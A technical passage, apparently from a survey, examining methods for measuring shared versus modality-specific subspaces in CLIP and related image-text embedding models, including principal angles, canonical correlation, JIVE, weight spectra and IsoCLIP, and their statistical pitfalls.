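With $k=50$ and $d=512$, the overlap of random subspaces has a standard deviation of only 0.0025. An overlap of 0.12 would then be nine standard deviations above chance, even though a mean squared cosine of 0.12 corresponds to an angle of 70 degrees. This kind of significance test is therefore nearly useless for deciding whether two subspaces are close to orthogonal. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found that the spread differed noticeably from the formula even for the kind of weight pairing that most resembled random subspaces, which is another reason for caution.

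As the subspaces grow, overlap stops being optional. For any two subspaces $A$ and $B$,

$$\dim(A\cap B)=\dim A+\dim B-\dim(A+B).$$

Two 300-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional space share at least $300+300-512=88$ dimensions. At least 88 of their principal angles are therefore zero, and their overlap is at least 0.29 (chance gives 0.59). An image subspace and a text subspace of these sizes cannot be fully orthogonal. Zhao's split is still possible, but its shared part would need at least 88 dimensions. At that minimum, the 212 image-specific and 212 text-specific dimensions would exactly fill the rest of the space.

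Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, plot the principal angles between CLIP's image and text subspaces and take the zeros as a sign of overlapping dimensions. The zeros do mark overlap, but only those beyond the number forced by the subspaces' dimensions are evidence about the model. The average overlap can also hide the angle that matters. In the theoretical part of the same paper, images and text each lie in a hyperplane, a subspace with one dimension fewer than the whole, and the angle between the two hyperplanes determines the modality gap. Two hyperplanes in 512 dimensions have 510 principal angles of zero and one that can vary. If that one is 90 degrees, the average overlap is still $510/511=0.998$.

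### Using the pairs: the cross-covariance

To find out whether a picture and its caption vary together, one can look for a unit vector $p$ in image space and a unit vector $q$ in text space such that the scores $p\cdot x$ and $q\cdot y$ have the largest possible covariance. A singular value decomposition finds this pair and all the later ones in one step:

$$C_{IT}=\sum_j \sigma_j\,p_j q_j^\top .$$

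The vectors $p_j$ are mutually perpendicular, and so are the $q_j$. This is one version of partial least squares. The classical version instead requires successive scores to be uncorrelated, so the two versions give the same first pair but can differ on later pairs.

Each pair of directions comes with two numbers. The singular value $\sigma_j$ is the covariance of the two scores, and the dot product $p_j\cdot q_j$ is the cosine of the angle between the image direction and the text direction. Together they account for the similarity of matched pairs after centering:

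$$\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)\cdot(y_i-\bar y)=\operatorname{tr}(C_{IT})=\sum_j\sigma_j\,(p_j\cdot q_j).$$

A pair of directions raises the average similarity of matches only if the scores vary together and the directions agree.

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *COMET*, applied this procedure in full to a model that embeds audio and text in 1,024 dimensions. The singular values fell almost to zero within the first 100 pairs of directions. The dot products between paired directions rose briefly, then also fell almost to zero within the first 100 pairs. Zhu and colleagues computed the means and directions from training clips and kept them unchanged when measuring unseen clips. On the unseen clips, the products of direction $j$ with direction $j$ contributed an average of 0.1937 (in absolute value) to the similarity of a true pair, of which the first 100 pairs of directions accounted for 0.1931.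 Interactions between differently numbered directions contributed 0.0326. Retrieval ranked the right clip first for 17.3 per cent of captions with only the first 100 coordinates, and for 17.4 per cent with all 1,024.

The remaining 924 directions still held about a seventh of the variance. Zhu and colleagues call them a "modality-private tail", but the decomposition alone doesn't establish that these directions are specific to one modality. A singular value near zero means that the two scores have almost no linear relation. That could be because the tail holds modality-specific content, but also because it holds noise, which Zhu and colleagues allow for, or shared content that the encoders express non-linearly.

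When Zhu and colleagues kept only the 100 leading directions of each modality, found separately, recall at 1 fell to 0.06 per cent. The test compared the first audio coordinate with the first text coordinate, the second with the second and so on, although nothing had matched these coordinates to one another. Even identical subspaces could fail such a test, so the result doesn't show that the two subspaces are far apart.

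The main weakness of the method is that covariance mixes two things:

$$\sigma_j=\operatorname{corr}(p_j\cdot x,\;q_j\cdot y)\times\operatorname{sd}(p_j\cdot x)\times\operatorname{sd}(q_j\cdot y).$$

Ranking by covariance can place strong variation that is barely related across modalities above weak variation that is almost fully shared. For example, scores with standard deviations of 3 and a correlation of 0.2 have a covariance of 1.8, while scores with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 have a covariance of 0.9. A single direction can also combine several concepts. In the audio study, the sentences that scored highest on the first text direction described traffic and birdsong together.

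### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis removes the influence of variance. It looks for the linear scores $a\cdot x$ and $b\cdot y$ with the highest correlation, then for further scores uncorrelated with the earlier ones. In practice one first rescales each modality so that it varies equally in all directions (whitening) and then takes singular values:

$$M=C_I^{-1/2}\,C_{IT}\,C_T^{-1/2}=\sum_j\rho_j\,u_jv_j^\top .$$

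The $\rho_j$ are the canonical correlations. They stay the same under any invertible linear map of the image embeddings or the text embeddings, so a direction with very little variance counts as much as the direction with the most.

Because of that same property, canonical correlation does not depend on the angle between the image and text directions. In the earlier example of a concept with perpendicular image and text directions, $x=s\,e_1$ and $y=s\,e_2$, where $s$ has variance 1. The scores $e_1\cdot x$ and $e_2\cdot y$ are equal for every pair, so the canonical correlation is 1, even though the overlap is 0 and the text direction captures none of the image variance. The cross-covariance is $e_1e_2^\top$, with a singular value of 1 and a dot product of 0 between its paired directions.

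Now suppose both modalities vary along $e_1$, which tracks brightness in the images and sentence length in the captions. If these two properties are independent, the angle is 0 and the overlap is 1, but the canonical correlation is 0.

The disagreement arises because canonical correlations and the angles in the previous sections compare subspaces of different spaces. A canonical correlation is the cosine of a principal angle, and *Angle-Based Joint and Individual Variation Explained* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) makes clear which one. A linear score gives one number per picture, so $n$ pictures give a list of $n$ numbers. All the lists obtainable from the images form a subspace of an $n$-dimensional space whose axes are the samples, and the lists from the captions form another. Canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between these two score subspaces. The angles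 in the previous sections are between subspaces of the $d$-dimensional embedding space, whose axes are the embedding coordinates.

Score subspaces can be compared even when the embeddings share no coordinates, in which case angles between their directions are undefined. *TowerBridge* (2026) uses this to compare trained models, some with embeddings of different lengths, through their responses to the same 30,000 COCO images and captions.

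The price is a strong tendency to find correlations in noise. After centering, the scores lie in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. With 1,000 pairs and two 512-dimensional embeddings, the dimension formula forces the score subspaces to share $512+512-999=25$ dimensions, so 25 canonical correlations equal exactly 1 even if every caption belongs to the wrong picture. More data helps slowly. For two sets of independent Gaussian noise, random-matrix theory puts the largest canonical correlation near

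$$2\sqrt{c(1-c)},\qquad c=d/n<\tfrac12 .$$

With $d=512$, the largest canonical correlation expected by chance between unrelated image and text embeddings is 0.61 for 5,000 pairs, 0.26 for 30,000 and 0.05 for a million. A top correlation of 0.6 on the 5,000 images of the COCO test set, each with one caption, would therefore be no evidence of shared content unless the same directions stayed correlated on other data.

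In *Joint and individual variation explained (JIVE)*, Lock, Hoadley and colleagues (2013) simulated two data sets with 50 variables each, measured on the same 100 objects, and planted one common pattern. The first pair of canonical scores had a very high correlation but almost no relation to the planted pattern. One perfect correlation was guaranteed whatever the data, because $50+50>99$. Partial least squares did poorly on the same data for the opposite reason, because strong patterns specific to each data set pulled its directions away from the common one.

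The usual remedies are to reduce each modality to its leading directions first, or to add a small constant to the diagonals of $C_I$ and $C_T$ before inverting them.

### Joint and individual variation: a statistical precedent

Statisticians faced the same problem before CLIP existed, in biology, where several instruments measure the same tissue samples. The JIVE method of Lock and colleagues addresses it directly. Put the centered image embeddings into a matrix $X_I$ and the text embeddings into $X_T$, with one column per pair. JIVE models them as

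$$X_I=J_I+A_I+E_I,\qquad X_T=J_T+A_T+E_T .$$

The joint parts $J_I$ and $J_T$ are built from one common set of sample patterns, the individual parts $A_I$ and $A_T$ each have few dimensions, and the rest is noise. The algorithm fits the joint part to the data minus the individual parts, then fits each individual part to the data minus the joint part, and repeats both steps until the error stops falling. A permutation test determines the numbers of dimensions.

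In 234 brain tumors, Lock and colleagues compared the activity of 23,293 genes with the levels of 534 microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes. They found 5 dimensions shared by both datasets, 33 specific to the genes and 13 specific to the microRNAs. The shared dimensions explained 23 per cent of the microRNA variation and 14 per cent of the gene variation. The gene-specific dimensions, which are unrelated to the microRNAs, explained a further 58 per cent of the gene variation. A similar breakdown would be useful for pictures and captions.

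It would not establish Zhao's split, though. JIVE requires the joint and individual sample patterns to be uncorrelated. It does not require their directions in feature space to be perpendicular, and Lock and colleagues point out that the decomposition is unique without that. Suppose captions express only $s$, and images have the embedding

$$x=s\,e_1+t\,\frac{e_1+e_2}{\sqrt2},$$

with $t$ uncorrelated with $s$. JIVE would correctly assign $s\,e_1$ to the joint part and the rest to the individual part. But the two directions are 45 degrees apart, and projecting $x$ onto $e_1$ gives $s+t/\sqrt2$, a mixture. One can still recover $s$ by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. So the shared information is linearly separable here, while an orthogonal split is absent.

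Feng and colleagues replaced the alternating algorithm, which was slow and not guaranteed to meet its own definitions, with AJIVE, a method based on angles. AJIVE first reduces each data set to its leading dimensions. It then computes the principal angles between the two score subspaces and counts a dimension as joint if its angle passes two tests. The angle must be smaller than random subspaces of the same sizes would usually produce, and small enough that noise could have caused it in a dimension that is really common to both data sets. The second test improves on a simple comparison with chance, because two different but correlated patterns can easily be closer than random subspaces usually are. In Feng and colleagues' simulated example, the individual patterns of the two data sets are 45 degrees apart, and AJIVE keeps them out of the joint part. Finally, AJIVE projects each data set onto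 the joint score subspace and its complement.

These methods can give different results when content is only partly shared. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small constructed example. One data set contains four independent factors. The other contains an exact copy of the first, a noisy copy of the second (correlation 0.7) and very noisy copies of the third and fourth (correlation 0.3). Methods that erase every linear trace of the second data set from the first remove all four factors. JIVE with one joint dimension leaves the second factor wholly in the individual part, and so does AJIVE when each data set keeps all four dimensions. Canonical correlation with a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 removes the first two factors and keeps the others. None of these results is wrong, because when factors are shared to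 different degrees, the analyst has to choose where to draw the boundary between shared and specific.

### Can a classifier tell images from text?

Another method is to train a linear classifier to predict whether an embedding $z$ came from an image or a text. Logistic regression, for example, learns a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$, and estimates the probability that $z$ came from an image as $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)})$. If it classifies new embeddings accurately, the two modalities differ along $w$.

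That is much less than it seems. Take the construction with one modality axis again, and make the axis tiny:

$$x_i=(0.99995\,w_i,\ 0.01),\qquad y_i=(0.99995\,w_i,\ -0.01),$$

where $w_i$ is a unit vector common to picture $i$ and its caption. Every picture has a cosine of 0.9998 with its caption, and all the content is shared. Yet the sign of the last coordinate identifies the modality every time, although that coordinate accounts for only a ten-thousandth of the squared length. One constant offset is enough for perfect classification. The flawless separation that Bangachev and colleagues found in SigLIP is therefore compatible with a space that has no modality-specific content at all.

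A classifier can also fail where such content exists. Suppose images encode the camera angle along $e_1$, with mean zero, and text embeddings are always zero there. This is as clear a case of an image-specific direction as one could ask for. But with equal numbers of images and texts, the gradient of the logistic loss at $w=0$, $b=0$ is

$$-\tfrac14(\bar x-\bar y),$$

which vanishes when the means agree. Since the loss is convex, zero weights are then the best solution, and the classifier can only guess. Logistic regression finds differences between averages, whereas content that varies from picture to picture shows up in the covariance.

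Iterative removal extends the method from one direction to several. One trains the classifier, deletes its direction from every embedding,

$$z\ \leftarrow\ z-\frac{w\cdot z}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

trains a new classifier on what remains, and continues until accuracy on new data falls to chance. The deleted directions then span a candidate for the modality-specific subspace. After that, no linear classifier of this type can recover the modality, which is useful if that was the aim. As a measurement it has problems. The number of rounds isn't the number of modality-specific dimensions, even in the simplest case. A classifier tends to favor directions with little variance within each modality, so $w$ need not point along the gap vector. If the two are 30 degrees apart, deleting $w$ leaves half of the offset in place, and a second classifier can find it. Two rounds, or more, can thus come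 from a single constant vector. Subtracting each modality's mean would have removed it in one step. The procedure also doesn't indicate whether a deleted direction belonged to images or to text, or whether it carried shared content as well, which is a question for ablation experiments.

### Choices that change the answer

The measured overlap between image and text subspaces depends on how the embeddings are centered. Suppose image embeddings have their mean along $e_1$ and vary along $e_2$, while text embeddings also have their mean along $e_1$ but vary along $e_3$. Without centering, the two leading directions of each modality include $e_1$, and the overlap is 0.5. After subtracting each modality's own mean, only $e_2$ and $e_3$ are left, and the overlap is 0. Subtracting one common mean from all embeddings leaves the modality gap in the data. With a gap vector of length 0.82, as in CLIP,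 the gap adds $0.82^2/4\approx0.17$ to the pooled variance along its direction. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026), which studies subspaces for unsafe content in text encoders, centers embeddings when comparing how categories vary, but not when examining what deleting a subspace would do to the actual embeddings.

**The rank cut-off.** The measured overlap depends on $k$, the number of directions kept, and is always 1 when $k=d$. In the simulated data of Feng and colleagues, about 80 per cent of the joint pattern lay in the third-strongest direction of one data set. When they kept two directions from each data set, AJIVE found no joint dimension. When they kept the correct numbers, two and three, it found the one joint dimension. When they kept three from each, it could no longer rule out a second, false one. Grzywaczewski and colleagues set their cut-off at the bend in a plot of eigenvalues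 and use the same threshold for all models, but they acknowledge that the best value probably depends on the model and the data. Plotting the overlap for many values of $k$, alongside $k/d$, is more informative than reporting it for one.

**Unequal variance.** Every CLIP embedding has length 1, so the total variance is $1-\lVert\bar x\rVert^2$ for images and $1-\lVert\bar y\rVert^2$ for text, where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the mean embeddings. The modality with more tightly clustered embeddings has less variance and therefore less influence on a pooled analysis. Grzywaczewski and colleagues rescale each modality's covariance matrix to a total variance of 1 before averaging the two, and JIVE rescales its data sets in a similar way. Rescaling equalizes the total variance, but one modality's variance can still be spread over ten directions and the other's over two hundred.

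**Sample size.** Two samples from the same source don't give the same subspace. Park and colleagues split the terms for each unsafe category into two separate groups and compared the resulting subspaces. The overlap was 0.34 with 5 terms per group, 0.56 with 10 and 0.65 with 20. An overlap of 0.65 between images and text might therefore be as high as the data allow. Splitting each modality's data in half and measuring the overlap between the halves gives a realistic upper limit, and $k/d$ gives a lower one. Having several captions per image can also inflate the apparent sample size. COCO's test set has 25,000 captions but only 5,000 independent images.

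Any method that searches for the best directions will find some that fit chance patterns in the sample, so the directions need to be tested on held-out data. Even the modality classifier has this problem, since a hyperplane in 512 dimensions can separate any 513 points in general position, however they are labelled. Zhu and colleagues tested their directions on new clips, and also tested directions from one audio collection on another. Sharma and Saxena estimate the leading direction of the pooled embeddings on one part of the data and compare it with an independently estimated gap vector. In paired data, all captions of a picture have to be kept together, either in the data used for fitting or in the held-out data.

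The directions also depend on the choice of data set, which new data from the same source doesn't reveal. When Grzywaczewski and colleagues looked for the images with the largest components in CLIP's low-variance directions, they mostly found placeholders for missing pictures. With directions estimated from ImageNet alone, they found pictures related to Marvel films. Similarly, a classifier given images and captions from different collections may separate them by subject instead of modality.

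**Baselines.** Random subspaces are the easiest baseline to use but the weakest, because real embeddings are never spread evenly. Park and colleagues found a mean overlap of 0.028 between different categories of unsafe terms, at ranks where chance gives about 0.01. But unrelated harmless categories had an overlap of 0.021, and groups of dog breeds had 0.076, so exceeding chance is weak evidence of common structure. For methods that use pairs, the natural baseline is to repeat the whole analysis many times with shuffled captions. Shuffling removes the matching but preserves each modality's mean and covariance matrix, so any remaining correlation is an artifact of sample size and dimension. It can't serve as a baseline for principal angles, captured variance or a modality classifier, because their results don't depend on the matching.

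| Method | Question it answers | Main pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Captured variance | How much of one modality's variance lies along the other's leading directions? | One strong direction can dominate the result |
| Principal angles, overlap | Do the two subspaces point the same way? | Large subspaces overlap by chance or by necessity |
| Cross-covariance, partial least squares | Along which directions do matched pairs vary together most? | High variance can outweigh low correlation |
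| Canonical correlation | Do the two modalities carry linearly related information? | It finds high correlations in noise and ignores angles |
| JIVE, AJIVE | How much variation follows patterns common to both modalities? | Results depend on the chosen ranks, and directions need not be orthogonal |
| Linear modality classifier | Do the averages of the two modalities differ? | One constant offset gives perfect accuracy |
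| Iterative removal | Which directions must go before a linear classifier fails? | The number of rounds is not a number of dimensions |

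## What do the spectra of CLIP's embeddings and weights show?

A spectrum is a sorted list of eigenvalues or singular values. For a set of embeddings, it lists the variances along the principal directions, and for a weight matrix, the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along particular directions. If CLIP's space split cleanly into shared and modality-specific parts, the border might appear in a spectrum as a sudden drop or a change of slope. Several groups looking for this border have found drops and changes of slope, but they put the border in very different places.

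### Overlap between the image and text subspaces

Yi and colleagues embedded the COCO validation set with CLIP ViT-B/32 and computed the singular values of the image and text embeddings separately. They did not subtract the means first, so the leading singular vector in each modality is the mean direction, which accounts for about half of the total sum of squares. The spectrum then falls quickly, and fewer than ten directions account for more than 1 per cent each.

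In *The Convergent Representation of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Yi, Douady and Chen built a subspace for each modality by keeping as many directions as it took to reach 99 per cent of the sum of squares. They computed the principal angles between the two subspaces and counted an angle as zero if its cosine exceeded 0.999, which means an angle below about 2.6 degrees. They counted 212 such angles, which gives the intersection of the subspaces 212 dimensions. They argue that matched pairs line up once both embeddings are projected onto this intersection and rescaled.

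So 212 of the 512 dimensions look shared, but the sizes of the two subspaces may force some of that overlap. If each modality needs 362 directions to reach 99 per cent, the dimension formula gives a minimum overlap of exactly 212, and the result is pure arithmetic. With 300 directions each, the minimum is 88, which leaves 124 that reveal something about the model. With 256 each, nothing is forced, and two random subspaces of that size would have only about seven angles small enough to pass the test. (The two sizes can't add up to more than 724, because every forced angle is zero and passes.)

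Sizes of 300 or more are plausible. According to *DEFTS*, it takes 241 directions in the same model to capture only 95 per cent of the variance around the mean for the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Since the mean direction holds half of the sum of squares in the COCO data, the 99 per cent rule corresponds to about 98 per cent of the variance around the mean. So a good part of the 212 is probably forced. Even the unforced part would only show shared directions, not shared information, because principal angles don't depend on which caption belongs to which picture.

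Yi and colleagues also use a ten-dimensional version of the intersection. They argue that ten directions are enough to capture the essential information because fewer than ten hold more than 1 per cent each. This doesn't follow, because four hundred directions with 0.1 per cent each would together hold 40 per cent.

### Directions along which neither modality varies much

The 99 per cent rule discards directions that have little variance but still have some. Grzywaczewski and colleagues studied the low-variance end of the spectrum. They computed a text covariance matrix from a million LAION captions, and an image covariance matrix from ImageNet's 1.2 million training images and about 250,000 LAION images. They scaled both matrices to a total variance of 1, averaged them, and selected the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below about $10^{-3.6}$, or 0.00025. In all the models they tested, the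 eigenvalues drop sharply just past that point.

If a direction has low variance on average across the two modalities, it has low variance in both, because variances can't be negative. When the average is below 0.00025, each modality has less than 0.0005 of its variance there. Grzywaczewski and colleagues call these directions shared noise. To test whether the directions are noise, the researchers deleted them and measured zero-shot classification on ImageNet, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the model's top five. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions, 500 times.

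| Model | Dimensions | Low-variance directions | Top-5 accuracy, full embedding (%) | Low-variance directions deleted (%) | Random directions deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 512 | 14 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 512 | 21 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 768 | 164 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.3 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 768 | 118 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 768 | 185 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 85.2 |
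| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 1,024 | 405 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 83.9 |

The most striking result is in the last row, where deleting a selected 40 per cent of SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16's dimensions lowers top-5 accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 5.1 for random deletion. The test has little power for the smaller CLIP models, because deleting 14 random directions out of 512 hardly lowers accuracy either. Top-5 accuracy also wouldn't fall if the deletion removed only information finer than what is needed to get an object's name into the top five.

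The jump from 14 directions to 405 is partly due to the fixed cut-off. The total variance is always 1, so the average eigenvalue is 1/512 in the smallest models, about eight times the cut-off, and 1/1,024 in the largest, about four times the cut-off. A direction in a large model therefore counts as noise more easily. The count also depends on the rule used, even for the same model. In CLIP ViT-B/32, the rule that Yi and colleagues applied to COCO must have left out at least 150 directions in one modality or the other, compared with 14 here.

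The directions in which image embeddings vary least are similar across image classes. Grzywaczewski and colleagues found the lowest-variance directions for each ImageNet class separately and compared them with those for the full set. The overlap was above 0.9 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16, against 0.21 and 0.40 for random subspaces, and above 0.5 for most of the other models. One possible reason is that the final image projection matrix shrinks some directions of the joint space almost to zero, so embeddings vary little along them whatever the images show. The comparison used only images, so it does not show whether the low-variance directions of text embeddings are equally stable across topics.

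Some of this may not be noise, because rare content also has low variance. If a feature appears in one picture out of 10,000 and moves the embedding by 0.5, it contributes a variance of only 0.000025, well under the cut-off. The placeholder images that Grzywaczewski and colleagues found along these directions in CLIP ViT-L/14 fit that description. A direction that picks out "this image is no longer available" carries information, though it doesn't help classify ImageNet.

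Such directions don't fit naturally into any of Zhao's three subspaces. They can't be image-specific or text-specific, because they look the same in both modalities, and they hold little or none of the meaning that the shared subspace is supposed to contain. A description of CLIP's space needs a fourth component for them. Any method that counts common directions without checking what they encode will count these as shared.

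However, each covariance matrix measures variation around its own modality's mean, so a direction with almost no variance can still separate images from text by a constant offset. For example, neither modality varies at all along the modality axis in the construction from the first section, so this method would classify that axis as noise. Deleting it would raise the cosine of every match from 0.30 to 1.

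The low-variance directions could contain a small part of SigLIP's modality gap and practically none of CLIP's. Deleting them raised the mean cosine of matched LAION pairs by 0.016 in SigLIP ViT-B/16, but by only 0.0003 in CLIP ViT-B/32. If the image and text means lie at equal distances on opposite sides of zero in the deleted subspace, and rescaling is ignored, these rises correspond to offsets of about 0.25 and 0.03 between the means. The full gap vectors on COCO have lengths of 1.04 and 0.82, respectively. The rises could also have another cause, because deleting any component that adds nothing to the dot product shortens both vectors and so raises a positive cosine. Grzywaczewski and colleagues leave the connection with the modality gap to future work.

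### IsoCLIP: reading a split from the weights

All these spectra depend on which pictures and captions one feeds to the model. Magistri and colleagues avoid that by analyzing the weights alone. Their method, IsoCLIP, starts from the product of the two projection matrices,

$$\Psi = W_I^\top W_T,$$

which, as the first section showed, is all that the numerator of CLIP's similarity score takes from them. Its singular value decomposition, $\Psi=\sum_j \sigma_j u_j v_j^\top$, turns that numerator into a weighted sum:

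$$f^\top \Psi\, g = \sum_j \sigma_j\,(u_j\cdot f)(v_j\cdot g).$$

Each $u_j$ is a direction in the image encoder's output, before projection, and $v_j$ is its partner in the text encoder's output. The singular value $\sigma_j$ is the model's weight on agreement between the two. The cross-covariance method in the previous section also produced weighted pairs of directions, but it computed them from data, while these come from two publicly available matrices. Rotating the joint space doesn't change them, because a common rotation cancels in the product of the matrices.

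The case for looking at $\Psi$ rests on how training changes an image's features. With $s$ for the cosine of a picture and its caption, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial f}=\frac{\Psi g}{\lVert W_I f\rVert\,\lVert W_T g\rVert}-s\,\frac{W_I^\top W_I f}{\lVert W_I f\rVert^2}.$$

The features $g$ of the caption and those of all the wrong captions in the batch enter through $\Psi$. The other matrix, $W_I^\top W_I$, multiplies only the picture's own features and corrects for their length, but it also determines the cosine between two pictures. Magistri and colleagues conclude that training never fits $W_I^\top W_I$ for comparing pictures, and they look for better directions in $\Psi$.

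They plotted the singular values of $\Psi$ for CLIP and OpenCLIP versions of ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. All four curves are steep at both ends and fairly flat in between. Magistri and colleagues interpret the flat middle as the shared semantic subspace, because features pass between the modalities there with little distortion, and the two ends as modality-specific. IsoCLIP drops the first $k_t$ and the last $k_b$ pairs. If the columns of $U_S$ and $V_S$ are the directions that remain, the filtered projections are

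$$\widehat W_I = W_I\,U_S U_S^\top,\qquad \widehat W_T = W_T\,V_S V_S^\top .$$

To find out what different parts of the spectrum contain, they kept only 50 pairs of directions at a time in CLIP ViT-B/16, then searched for images similar to a given image and captions similar to a given caption. With the top 50 pairs, nearly everything looked similar, so matches and mismatches were hard to tell apart. With the bottom 50, similarities were lower, but matches and mismatches were no easier to tell apart. The middle 50 gave by far the best results in both searches. On a collection of bird photographs, adding directions from either end to the middle 50 made image search worse.

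The top directions harmed image search more than text search, and the bottom directions did the opposite. Magistri and colleagues infer from this that the top directions are mainly text-specific and the bottom ones mainly image-specific.

The full method improved image search in every model tested. The scores below are mean average precision (mAP), averaged over 13 image collections and three caption collections. An mAP of 100 means that every correct item ranks ahead of every wrong one.

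| Model | Image search, before → after | Pairs dropped for images (top / bottom) | Text search, before → after | Pairs dropped for text (top / bottom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 40.9 → 45.1 | 150 / 50 | 37.7 → 41.9 | 20 / 100 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 46.3 → 52.8 | 200 / 50 | 37.3 → 41.2 | 10 / 50 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 54.3 → 60.7 | 250 / 200 | 38.2 → 43.0 | 10 / 300 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 56.3 → 58.6 | 100 / 100 | 42.3 → 45.3 | 2 / 150 |

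These are large gains for a change that needs no training and adds no search time. An earlier method, which converts each query image into an artificial word, reached 49.4 mAP with ViT-B/16. It took almost two seconds per query, compared with six milliseconds for IsoCLIP.

### Is the middle band the shared subspace?

The middle band can be a good filter for image search without being a subspace that both modalities share. The columns of dropped pairs in the table give the first reason to doubt that it is shared. If it were, it should have the same limits whichever modality one searches, but in ViT-B/16, image search works best with 262 of the 512 pairs and text search with 452. The limits also don't follow the shape of the spectrum. The steep part at the top covers only about 50 pairs, but the image version drops 200 from the top, so about 150 of the discarded pairs come from the region that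 is supposed to be shared.

The reason is that Magistri and colleagues chose the limits by search performance, using the object photographs of Caltech101 for images and COCO for text. The limits also worked well on the other collections, so their success there isn't due to tuning on the test data, although the averages do include Caltech101 and COCO. The procedure selects whatever helps to find similar pictures and doesn't take flatness into account.

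A flat spectrum would be weak evidence anyway. If the rows of $W_I$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and so are the rows of $W_T$, then every nonzero singular value of $\Psi$ equals 1. The spectrum is then flat even if the encoders have learned nothing and the modalities have no content in common. A singular value describes how the weights connect two directions, but not whether pictures and captions vary along those directions, or whether they vary together.

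The right angles between the bands come for free as well. In the joint space, $u_j$ lands on $W_I u_j$ and $v_k$ lands on $W_T v_k$, and their dot product is

$$(W_I u_j)\cdot(W_T v_k)=u_j^\top\Psi\,v_k=\begin{cases}\sigma_j & \text{if } j=k,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

So the middle band of the images is always perpendicular to the top and bottom bands of the text. Zhao's split requires this, among other conditions, but it holds for any two matrices and any choice of band limits, so it isn't a finding about CLIP. Zhao's other conditions don't follow. Two image directions $W_I u_j$ and $W_I u_k$ need not be perpendicular to each other, so the retained and discarded parts of an image embedding can overlap. The middle band also consists of two subspaces, one in each encoder's output, which need not map to the same subspace of the joint space.

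The label "text-specific" also fits the top directions badly. They have the largest weights in the sum that produces image-text similarity, but if pictures had no component along $u_j$, the product $(u_j\cdot f)(v_j\cdot g)$ would be zero and the large weight would have no effect. The very high similarities in the top band suggest instead that all pictures have a large and nearly constant component there. Such a component is useless for telling pictures apart, which would explain the poor image search. But a constant offset isn't text-specific content, and it may have more to do with the images' mean, and so perhaps with the modality gap.

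Magistri and colleagues report that the filtered projections make text-to-image retrieval worse, which is the result hardest to reconcile with their interpretation. They give no figures, so the size of the loss is unknown. Deleting directions that were modality-specific in Zhao's sense would leave every image-text dot product unchanged, so only the rescaling of the shortened vectors could change the rankings. That might account for part of the loss. Magistri and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that training optimized the whole of $\Psi$ for matching images with text, so the original projections are the best ones for that task. That is reasonable, but it implies that the two ends of the spectrum also help with matching, so the middle band may well be in the shared subspace but is unlikely to be all of it.

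### Where the gains in image search come from

Part of the improvement comes from evening out the weights. Magistri and colleagues also set all the singular values of $W_I$ to 1, which keeps every direction but stops a few heavily weighted ones from dominating the comparison. This raised ViT-B/16 from 46.3 to 49.0 mAP. Skipping the projection and comparing the encoder's raw features gave 48.4. Equal weights therefore account for 2.7 of the 6.5 points gained, and the remaining 3.8 depend on the choice of directions. In ViT-L/14, equal weights account for 1.7 of the 6.4 points.

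Herzog and Wang explain gains of this sort without appealing to modality-specific directions. They deny that CLIP's image-image similarities are faulty. Earlier work had illustrated the supposed fault with dog and cat photographs, on which CLIP ViT-B/16 reaches 99.3 mAP when the query is text but only 87.1 when it is an image. Herzog and Wang ran the image-query test on two DINO models, which are trained on images alone, and both scored lower than CLIP, at 81.8 and 84.3. Since models trained only on images share the weakness, the missing image-image term in CLIP's loss can't explain it.

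Their own explanation is that the task is ambiguous. A dog on a sofa resembles a cat on a sofa in many respects, and a query picture, unlike a text query, doesn't indicate that only the species matters. On this view, any filter that removes backgrounds and style will improve the score on a benchmark that grades only the main object. IsoCLIP's results on dog and cat photographs fit this explanation as well as the original interpretation. The overlap between dog-dog and dog-cat similarities fell from 0.464 to 0.293, as one would expect if the method removed backgrounds such as the sofa. Such backgrounds are not image-specific content, since a caption can also mention a sofa.

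The results for SigLIP 2 point the same way. Its training includes losses that use only images, so it should have less need of repair. IsoCLIP nevertheless raised its image search from 59.0 to 61.7 mAP, after dropping 350 top pairs and 50 bottom ones. (SigLIP 2's image projection isn't linear, so Magistri and colleagues had to replace it with a rough linear approximation to compute $\Psi$ at all.)

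### Projecting images onto the directions of text

If keeping the directions that matter for naming objects helps, those directions can be found from text. Herzog and Wang embedded "a photo of x" for every ImageNet class name and took the leading principal components of the resulting vectors, half as many as the space has dimensions. They then compared images only within that subspace, using ImageNet's names for every test collection. They conclude that focusing on class-relevant directions in this way is enough for the best results in image search and in classification from a few examples.

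*DEFTS*, from November 2026, tests the idea with each collection's own class names. If $P$ is the projection onto the span of the name embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_K$, then $x\cdot e_i=(Px)\cdot e_i$ for every image embedding $x$ and every name. Zero-shot classification therefore ignores the part of an image embedding outside the span, so it can't show whether that part is useful. To find out, the paper averages the embeddings of the labelled images in each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average, either in the full space or after projecting everything onto the span.

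With CLIP ViT-L/14 and 80 per cent of each collection used for training, the projected classifier was far more accurate than zero-shot classification, so the span retains much more information than zero-shot classification uses. Projecting onto the images' own leading directions at the same rank gave lower accuracy, so the benefit doesn't come merely from having fewer dimensions.

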